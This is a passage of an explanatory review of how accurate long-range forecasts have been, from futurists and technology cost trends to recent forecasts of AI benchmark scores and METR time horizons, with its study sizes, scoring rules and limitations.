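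Luu distrusts anyone who explains everything with one big idea, such as accelerating growth, quantum physics or environmental collapse. Even a sensible idea can mislead if a forecaster applies it everywhere. O'Neill noticed that earlier futurists had underestimated how quickly spaceflight would develop, so he predicted a great deal of spaceflight just before progress slowed. Luu had written nearly all of his study before reading the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, and was encouraged to find that Tetlock had reached similar conclusions from very different data.

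Expertise isn't enough to make forecasts accurate, though. People who build a technology know more about it than outsiders, but they also have more reason to believe it will arrive soon. Kurzweil founded a company in 1982 to build a voice-activated typewriter and wrongly predicted one by 1985. He later predicted that most text would be dictated to software by 2009, and even he gave himself only partial credit for that. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, said there was "no chance" of the iPhone gaining significant market share, although Luu thinks his information was as good as what the company's leaders had used so well a decade earlier.

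### How much the small samples can show

The clearest lesson is that futurists shouldn't grade themselves. Kurzweil rated his predictions at least 86% correct, but Armstrong's volunteers rated them below 50%, even with credit for "weakly true" predictions and two extra years for the 2009 predictions to come true. Armstrong himself checked ten randomly chosen predictions and found only five that were at least partly true. Luu's sample also gives good reason to doubt long lists of confident, dated predictions, because he chose the futurists without knowing how they would score and none of them did well.

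The evidence about why some predictors succeed is much weaker. Luu chose predictors he remembered as successful, then looked for what they had in common. Other people may have had the same knowledge and habits and been wrong, and he would have had no reason to remember them. Luu answers that Yegge kept making accurate predictions after Luu first noticed him, which makes pure luck less likely, but he doesn't say how many.

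Some of a futurist's predictions also depend on the same technology, so a record contains fewer independent predictions than it lists. All of Armstrong's assessors agreed that five of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were false, but all five were about lifelike virtual reality, so one error was counted five times. Dixon repeatedly lost points for expecting speech recognition to improve quickly. Treating such predictions as independent makes a percentage score look more precise than it is.

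None of these studies has a good baseline. Armstrong considered even 30% accuracy much better than chance, since a specific prediction can be wrong in far more ways than it can be right, but nobody knows what an ordinary well-informed person would have scored. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested asking non-experts which of a futurist's new predictions they believed and comparing the results ten years later. Another proposed using a self-described psychic's predictions as a control group.

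Luu meant his study partly as a warning about people who now forecast transformative AI, and he thought Bio Anchors repeated the futurists' mistakes. His percentages can't show whether it did, because a model that gives probabilities for one event is too different from a list of 59 confident claims about daily life. The habits he describes are easier to compare. Cotra listed the weak points of her model, and Lifland and Kokotajlo published a grade well below 100% for their own scenario. This is much closer to Yegge's practice than to Kurzweil's, although Lifland and Kokotajlo's grade also depended on how they chose to average.

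## Statistical studies of forecasting methods

Luu compared individual forecasters, but too few to tell whether a good record came from method or luck. Researchers can better separate the two by pooling hundreds of forecasts from many people and checking which methods did best.

### Technology forecasts grouped by method

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether accuracy depended on any of nine features of a forecast, such as its method, time span and kind of technology. The data came from a project for the US Defense Department. Analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, collected forecasts from government, industry and academic documents, then checked whether and when each predicted event had happened. They verified 310 forecasts in the original project and 1,055 in a 2012 extension, according to New Space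 Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

A forecast counted as successful if the event happened earlier or later than predicted by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a 1990 forecast that a technology would arrive in 2000 was successful if the technology arrived between 1997 and 2003.

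Only the forecasting method and the time span had a statistically significant effect on success. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range ones. The longer-range forecasts did worse even though they were allowed larger errors. A 15-year forecast could miss by four and a half years and still count as a success, while a two-year forecast could miss by only seven months.

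Quantitative methods beat qualitative ones on this test. But expert forecasts did better when Fye and colleagues counted how many predicted events had happened at all, regardless of date. They concluded that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. *Futurism's Track Record*, a blog post based on wide reading of old predictions, similarly suggests that futurists judge feasibility fairly well but are often too optimistic about dates. Fye and colleagues found no such optimism, since events were as likely to come early as late. Their count deserves more weight on that point than one reader's impression.

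The forecasting method explained only part of the variation in accuracy. New Space Economy reports that six of the eight methods in the larger sample beat a random guess, but that the analysts couldn't build a model to predict a forecast's accuracy from its features.

Open Philanthropy then paid for a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). It applied the same 30% rule to 435 forecasts from 16 reports, covering population, the economy and energy as well as technology. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

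| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded | Reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 1 |

The sample behind the clear lead of trends over experts is much smaller than it seems. Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the 16% is essentially that report's success rate. One NASA report supplied half the successes for quantitative trends. The 52 quantitative trend forecasts from other sources succeeded 37% of the time, about as often as the models. The ranking agrees with the earlier study, but would be weak evidence on its own.

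The two studies differ in their results on time spans. Mullins found success rates between 33% and 36% for forecasts made ten years ahead and for those made more than twenty years ahead, and 37% for forecasts about technology. In the earlier data, long forecasts had a success rate of 14%. Open Philanthropy had picked the reports partly for their careful analysis, which may explain some of the difference.

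The scoring rule also produced some odd results, because the follow-up study treated nearly every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) wrote that he had commissioned the study and found it hard to learn from. In notes that Open Philanthropy published with the essay, he cited a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985, just outside the allowed window.

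### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reported a much better result for long forecasts. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and each statement received at least four ratings. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76.

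Much of the gap between 76% and 14% comes from the scoring. A technology counted as available if, by 2020, any country had a fully tested prototype, a company offered it for sale, or anyone was using it, even experimentally. It didn't matter how early it had arrived. A 25-year forecast of an event that came eight years early would count as correct under this scoring but fail under the 30% rule.

Some of the statements also contradicted each other. One source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, and another predicted that no such guns would be available on ground or air platforms, so at least one of them was very likely to be right. On the other hand, the study penalized cautious writers by rewriting "it is possible, if research succeeds" as a flat prediction.

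The 76% also does not reflect technologies that arrived without anyone in the sample predicting them. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation than the subjective ratings, since an army can suffer as badly from a weapon it failed to foresee as from one it expected that never arrived. They nonetheless stood by the result in a later paper for NATO, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), which recommends long-term forecasts as a guide to managing research.

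The difference between kinds of technology is a finding that depends less on the scoring. Statements about sensing, communications and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found the same pattern in a list of a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener said in 1967 were very likely by 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, but fewer than half of those in other fields were. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than average.

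Albright's explanation was that computing already had steady trends in cost and capability by 1967, which forecasters could extend. This is encouraging for forecasts of computing prices, but less clearly relevant to forecasts of when a machine will be able to do a particular job.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Cost data test trend extrapolation more strictly, because nobody has to judge whether a vague prediction came true. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses between 10 and 39 years of cost and production figures for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. It compares six forecasting rules, three of which use a single variable.

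| Rule | What lowers the cost | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | The passing of time, *t* | cost = B × e^(−mt) |
| Wright's law | Cumulative production, *x* | cost = B × x^(−w) |
| Goddard's law | Annual production, *q* | cost = B × q^(−s) |

Moore's law here means any steady exponential fall in cost, not only that of computer chips. Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production, the total made so far, doubles, perhaps because manufacturers learn from experience. If the cut is 20% and cumulative production doubles every two years, costs fall by about 11% a year. The other three rules were Wright's law with a one-year delay, a combination of Wright's and Moore's laws, and a combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws.

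The researchers backtested each rule by fitting it to the data available up to a past year and comparing its forecasts with what followed. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The combination of Wright and Moore fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on new data, so the researchers dropped it from the main comparison. The combination of Wright and Goddard did worse than Wright alone over long periods. Nagy and colleagues blamed overfitting, in which a formula with more parameters fits accidents in the data that won't happen again.

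Moore's law and Wright's law performed so similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, Wright's law turns into Moore's law with m = w × g, so the two are hard to tell apart in the data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports a later test in which Wright's law was again only slightly better, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount.

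The rules make different forecasts once production growth changes. In the example above, if production starts doubling every four years instead of two, Moore's law still predicts that cost will fall 11% a year, but Wright's law predicts only 5%. Data from a period of steady growth, however long, cannot show which rule is right.

### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, wanted to know how far a forecaster can trust such a trend. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

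**this year's log cost = last year's log cost + drift + random shock**

The drift is the average yearly change in cost. The forecaster estimates it from the past *m* years and applies it to today's cost. In a random walk, an unusually expensive year becomes the new starting point, and later shocks add to it, whereas with an ordinary trend line, costs are expected to return to the line.

Two things can then go wrong over the next τ years. New shocks accumulate, and the forecaster may have estimated the drift badly. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error, in units of the technology's estimated yearly variance, is:

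**squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)**

The τ in the last bracket comes from new shocks, and τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, or growth rate. The drift's share of the squared error is therefore τ/(τ + m), which is more than half whenever the forecast horizon is longer than the data record. With five years of data, the share is half for a five-year forecast and 80% for a twenty-year forecast.

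Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five most recent yearly changes. The errors grew with the time span much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The formula fit well when they allowed good and bad years to cluster. They chose the strength of this clustering to match the observed errors, so the fit is not an entirely independent test, but a single value fit nearly every time span from one to 20 years.

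They then forecast the price of solar panels from 33 years of data. The table applies their formula to a starting price of $0.82 per watt in 2013, using their rounded estimates of a fall of about 10% a year and a yearly volatility of 15%.

| Year | Central forecast per watt | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
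| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

By 2030 the top of the range is about 60 times the bottom. The forecast is still informative, since it gives only about a 5% chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

One standard deviation in the 2030 forecast is a factor of 2.8 in price, or about ten years of progress at 10% a year. A forecast of when panels would reach 15 cents should therefore have been 2030, give or take roughly a decade. Technologies that improve faster also tend to fluctuate more, so their dates aren't much easier to predict. Given the average relation Farmer and Lafond found between speed and volatility, a drift five times as large makes the date of a forecast 17 years ahead only slightly more precise.

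Errors in their backtests also fell as they increased the number of past years used from 4 to 16, which suggests that growth rates in these industries were fairly stable and that the latest few years were not an especially good guide. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, they found some evidence that progress was slower than the trend implied.

The sample makes extrapolation look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. A forecaster in the 1960s couldn't have known to leave nuclear power out. They also used whatever data were available, and people are more likely to keep decades of price records for products that succeed.

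For computing, the simple rule may fail in the other direction. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that computers have improved superexponentially over very long periods, so a constant rate may be a good approximation only for about 50 years or less. This gives some support to forecasters who expect growth rates to rise, but a slow change over a century can't be used to predict whether AI's doubling time will shrink within two years.

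### Experts against trend lines

Farmer and Lafond thought forecasters should use expert opinion alongside trends, but they noted that some expert forecasts had been poor. Forecasts of American nuclear costs, for instance, were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

In 2021, Meng and colleagues compared past expert forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts they produced from Moore's and Wright's laws, checking both against 2019 costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* summarises the result as favouring the models, whose central forecasts were closer to the actual costs and whose ranges contained those costs much more often. Both approaches still underestimated progress in almost every technology. *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many published projections for solar panels and batteries remain too pessimistic.

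The models were therefore still inaccurate, even though they beat the experts. They were too pessimistic, whereas Farmer and Lafond's longest forecasts were slightly optimistic. This comparison can't show which bias is more common, because it covers only six technologies from one industry, in years when governments were subsidising several of them.

Experts may do better if forecasters ask them to describe a technology rather than predict its costs. The geothermal paper describes work by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each unit had to be customised. They then used data from older technologies to convert the answers into rates of cost reduction. In checks on solar and wind power, between 83% and 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

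That conversion still requires a choice of model. *The structure of technological learning* compares several defensible ways of applying a learning rate to equipment that makes hydrogen from water. For example, experience might spread across the world or stay within a region, and different components might learn separately. The projections differed substantially even with the same learning rate. titotal found the same problem when fitting several reasonable curves to AI time horizons.

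### Do complicated methods forecast better?

The failure of the larger formulas in the cost data fits a wider pattern. In 2015, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong reviewed 32 papers that compared simple forecasting methods with complex ones. They counted a method as simple if the forecast's users could understand every step. No paper showed, on balance, that complexity improved accuracy, and in the 25 papers that gave numbers, it raised the error by 27% on average. Armstrong had argued for simple methods for decades, so he wasn't a neutral reviewer, but the margin is large.

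Results from forecasting competitions are more mixed. Entrants in the M4 competition of 2018 forecast 100,000 separate series, many of them from business and economics. Twelve of the 17 most accurate entries combined several mostly statistical methods. All six entries that used only machine learning were less accurate than the organisers' simple benchmark, an average of three standard formulas. But the winner was a fairly complicated hybrid of a neural network and a statistical formula, and it beat the benchmark by almost 10%.

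In the M5 competition of 2020, entrants forecast 42,840 related series of daily Walmart sales and were given information about prices and holidays. Machine-learning methods took the top places, and the winner beat the best simple benchmark by more than 20%. Because the series were related, a complicated method could learn from one product how holidays affect another, which is harder with a mixture of unrelated series.

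Complexity seems to help when there is enough relevant data to estimate the extra parameters. AI timeline models have very little data to work with. For time horizons, titotal had only eleven data points. A 33-parameter timeline model also differs from the losing methods in these competitions because its makers set many parameters by judgment instead of fitting them. The model can't overfit in the usual sense, but forecasters can't check those parameters with a backtest either.

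The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that individual forecasters in a large 2022 tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suited the rules.

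### How far ahead can experts see?

In the best-known study of expert forecasts, Philip Tetlock asked specialists for the probabilities of political and economic events 1 to 25 years ahead. The questions had fixed options, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, so he could compare the experts with random guessing. He later said that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out".

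Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found the decline smaller than he had expected. The table converts the figures in Open Philanthropy's notes into approximate percentages, using Tetlock's explanation of the scores. Short-term means one or two years, and long-term mostly means three to five.

| Forecasts | Average gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Variation in outcomes predicted |
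|---|---:|---:|
| Experts, short-term | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 14 points | 13% |

Nobody in this table did very well. Experts were worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones over the longer period, which erased their small advantage over people forecasting outside their own field. But the scores don't drop sharply at five years, and very few ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published the scores in 2005.

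In 2023, Tetlock and his colleagues reported on the longer forecasts, which were made in 1988 and 1997 and concerned whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders within 5, 10 or 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster over time on borders, so the rate of decline depends on the subject. The researchers chose two slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, so the results probably don't extend to fast-changing ones.

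Tetlock's later tournaments, the Good Judgment Project, mostly used questions that closed within six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants were roughly at chance on a simple measure of whether they favoured the right answer. The best participants, whom he called superforecasters, were well above chance and about as accurate as they were four months before the close. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods, but accuracy over ten years can't be measured with questions that close within a year.

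### Why evidence beyond ten years is scarce

Muehlhauser looked for a study without serious flaws that graded a large, varied set of forecasts of ten years or more, but by 2019 he hadn't found one. Old forecasts rarely came with probabilities, and forecasters seldom planned to check them, so it is unclear how hard they tried to be accurate. As with the futurists' records, researchers also usually lack a baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the same year.

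Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which a chess computer might or might not satisfy. Others are precise. A 1980 forecast gave a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, only 4% above the actual figure of about 6.1 billion, while von Foerster's doomsday formula gave 6.9 billion. Precise forecasts tend to concern things that statisticians already count, which are the easiest to extrapolate. A study that grades only precise forecasts will therefore tend to overstate how well people foresee new kinds of events.

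Muehlhauser's unsuccessful search is consistent with the cost studies, because he was looking for forecasts on a mixture of subjects and set aside studies limited to quantities with a long statistical record. For those quantities, Farmer and Lafond's backtests provide thousands of forecasts, some twenty years long. However, the forecasts overlap heavily, and only a minority of the technologies had records long enough to test the longest spans.

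### What carries over to AI timelines

Trend extrapolation works tolerably well for a quantity that people have measured in the same units for a decade or more. The price of computing clearly meets this condition, and hardware prices and spending were the inputs that Cotra forecast best. Algorithmic progress meets it less well, because researchers disagree about what they are measuring.

The newer measures of AI ability have short records. The survey data behind the AI Futures Project's doubling time for coding uplift covered seven months, and Kokotajlo's simple calculation projected 21 months ahead. If uplift behaved like the costs in Farmer and Lafond's study, three quarters of the expected squared error would come from uncertainty about the true growth rate. Farmer and Lafond preferred long records, but that preference is hard to follow here. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up,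 so including older data would shift the estimate towards a pace that may no longer apply.

The near-tie between Moore's law and Wright's law is also a reason for caution in forecasting AI. AI ability, training compute and spending have all grown together, so past data can't easily show whether progress depends on time or on investment. Forecasts based on time will agree with those based on investment until spending slows down, and then they could differ by years.

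Using a trend to predict when a new capability will arrive requires knowing what level the trend must reach, a threshold the cost studies never had to estimate. Farmer and Lafond could calculate the chance that solar power would become cheaper than a rival because both prices are in dollars. There is no comparable measurement of the time horizon or coding uplift at which a company could do without its programmers.

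Fye and Mullins came closest to testing that step, since they graded forecast dates for actual events. In Mullins's sample, even quantitative trend forecasts succeeded less than half the time, despite generous windows. Under the same rule, Cotra's 2020 median of 2052 would count as a success if transformative AI arrived between about 2042 and 2062, while the window for Kokotajlo's August 2026 calculation of May 2028 would be about six months either way. Most events in those samples were easier to define than the automation of an occupation, so forecasts of AI milestones may succeed less often.

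## Forecasts of AI progress by experts, forecasters and crowds

Some AI forecasts made without a timeline model looked only a year or two ahead, so they can now be checked. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on four AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 13% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025, but a Google model reached 50% in June 2022. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (57% forecast, 68% actual), but overestimated progress in making image classifiers resistant to deliberate tampering.

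### Mathematics in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament started in the month of the MATH surprise and ran until October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, graded the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

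| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The results surprised both groups, but the superforecasters more. The result on any single question favours the experts' view of AI by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the four questions were independent, the combined odds would be about 65 to 1, but all four depended on language models improving, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

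The experts' advantage did not extend to climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts forecast 0.6 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between the two groups, though both did far better than educated members of the public.

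### A survey about 2025

A later survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, drew people who expected much faster progress. Its 421 respondents forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had worked on AI for five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

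| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench by more than the final score suggests. OpenAI announced o3, which already scored about 72%, while the survey was open. The forecasters expected a further gain of 16 points, but the actual gain was 9. Some had reasoned that benchmark scores usually rise quickly once they start to climb, and that companies work hard on this benchmark. Both points were sensible, and Epoch AI had no good explanation for why scores stopped at 81%.

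Forecasts for Cybench showed the opposite pattern. Some respondents noted that the tasks were hard but didn't extrapolate the existing trend in scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous.

The combined forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because of luck. The median was about 30% too low before o3 appeared and about 10% too high afterwards, and these errors partly cancelled.

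Respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

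Some respondents gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it on the benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue. The benchmark ranges were reasonably well calibrated, although seven questions about a single year are a small test.

### Cotra's 24 hours

In January 2026 Cotra forecast METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year. The record then was a little under five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra suspected that the recent pace was faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

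Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra wrote that 24 hours was no longer plausible and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

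The starting point was also uncertain, since METR gave Opus 4.5 a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If errors are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, that uncertainty alone gives a 60% range about as wide as Cotra's 15 to 40 hours. Some of the error is shared between models, so comparisons between them are more reliable than absolute figures, but her range still allowed for little uncertainty in the growth rate.

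On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

If a working week means 40 hours, the result is at the top of Cotra's January range and far below her March guess of 100 hours. The March guess may turn out to be less accurate than the January forecast, since 40 hours is 1.7 times her January median and 100 hours is 2.5 times the result. At the reported pace, the horizon would grow by only about 30% more before the end of December.

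However, the human times in the new set are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how errors in human times affect METR's results. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is more than the gap between 24 and 40 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So METR's data show fairly clearly that Cotra expected too little growth, but not how far off her figure in hours was.

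Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This probably made some of the earlier growth easier, but growth in 2026 happened well above 30 minutes.

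Cotra also forecast whether AI could do ten particular tasks by the end of 2026, giving five of them about an 80% chance each and five harder ones about 20%. She scored the forecasts in August, with help from two AI models, in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence. Of the easier five, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest Olympiad problem, and could probably produce a simple visual novel. A coherent four-minute film seemed on track, and she couldn't tell whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. Of the harder five, she counted only a publishable mathematics paper as achieved, and only "in spirit", because AI had found the proofs but might not have been able to write them up. She thought AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

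Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But the tally of about four easy successes and one hard one matches what her percentages implied for the full year, so these forecasts look much better than the one about time horizons.

### The jump that Greenblatt expected

Ryan Greenblatt made the opposite mistake a year earlier. At the start of 2025, he thought companies might get very fast progress from much more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. He considered a 50% horizon of eight hours plausible by August, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

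Ryan Greenblatt reviewed his forecasts in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The length of tasks that AI systems could complete had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, but he suspected that the faster growth reflected a single jump when o3 appeared. He cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

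Greenblatt then expected the time horizon to double every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5, that gives about 15 hours by November 2026, well short of a working week. An eight-hour horizon probably arrived in February 2026 with Opus 4.6, later than he had hoped. He was right that the jump hadn't come by August 2025, but he concluded from this that progress would be slower than it turned out to be.

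### Do people beat the trend line?

Cotra started from a trend and then adjusted it, so her forecast can be compared directly with that trend. The table adds two faster trends, calculated from Opus 4.5's horizon and its release in late November 2025.

| Forecast | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---:|
| Long-run trend since 2019 | Just under 20 hours |
| Cotra's adjusted median | 24 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 48 hours |
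| Tenfold growth a year | 61 hours |
| METR's measurement, November 2026 | About 40 hours |

Cotra's judgment was more accurate than the long-run trend, but the recent trend would have been more accurate still. METR's first report on time horizons had already suggested that doubling might take only four months. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), the source of the tenfold figure, was written after METR revised its estimates at the end of January. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used up a sizable share of companies' compute. Doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by November.

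In Farmer and Lafond's cost data, longer records gave smaller errors. For AI time horizons the shorter record did better, which nobody could have known in advance from the time horizons alone. In early 2025 a forecaster who expected a sharp break from the trend, as Greenblatt thought plausible, would have done worse than the trend, but a year later the cautious forecasters did worse. Someone has to judge which years to extend, so comparing people with trend lines is partly comparing people who pick different trends.

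In the other records, human forecasters show little advantage over trend extrapolation. The 2022 tournament's median forecast didn't beat the trend rule, and the 2025 survey had no such benchmark. On Cybench, forecasters who ignored the trend seem to have contributed to the error. On revenue, even a forecast based on the trend would have been too low. Tripling the correct end-of-2024 figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is closer than the median forecast of $16 billion but still far below the actual $30.4 billion.

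### *What 2026 Looks Like*, point by point

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario has a reputation for unusual accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he "got it all right", but then acknowledges several misses. A more useful account, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), grades 35 predictions about 2022 to 2024. Its printed totals contain an addition error, so the totals below are calculated from its yearly counts.

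| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | **19** | **9** | **7** |

Just over half of Kokotajlo's predictions were fully right, and the share fell from 78% of those about 2022 to 44% of those about 2024. That is a very good record for a story he never offered as a list of firm predictions. His predictions average 1.34 on the 0-to-2 scale that Arb Research used for science fiction writers, and Asimov's average 0.82. But Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average, compared with at most three for Kokotajlo's.

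The grading is also rough. The grader spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Kokotajlo's colleague Lifland. Some predictions, such as "the hype is building", were almost certain to come true, but others were impressive. Before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo predicted that AI revenue in 2023 would be high enough to repay training costs within about a year. He also predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which was close. His clearest mistakes were predicting that excitement would fade in 2024 and that new factories would ease the chip shortage.

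In Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo reviewed his predictions for the later years with an interviewer. He had predicted that by 2025 developers would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them work longer before answering, with several AI agents checking one another. He had also predicted that AI assistants would spread in 2026. Both predictions were correct, but he wrongly expected developers to make this progress by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. They used coding, mathematics and web research instead. He accepts that he was basically wrong to predict a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate political camps.

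He started with existing technology and repeatedly asked what the obvious next step was. For model sizes, he extended trends from Cotra's work. He thinks he was partly lucky with the exact years. People he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic found the essay about right when he wrote it, which suggests that well-informed insiders might have scored nearly as well.

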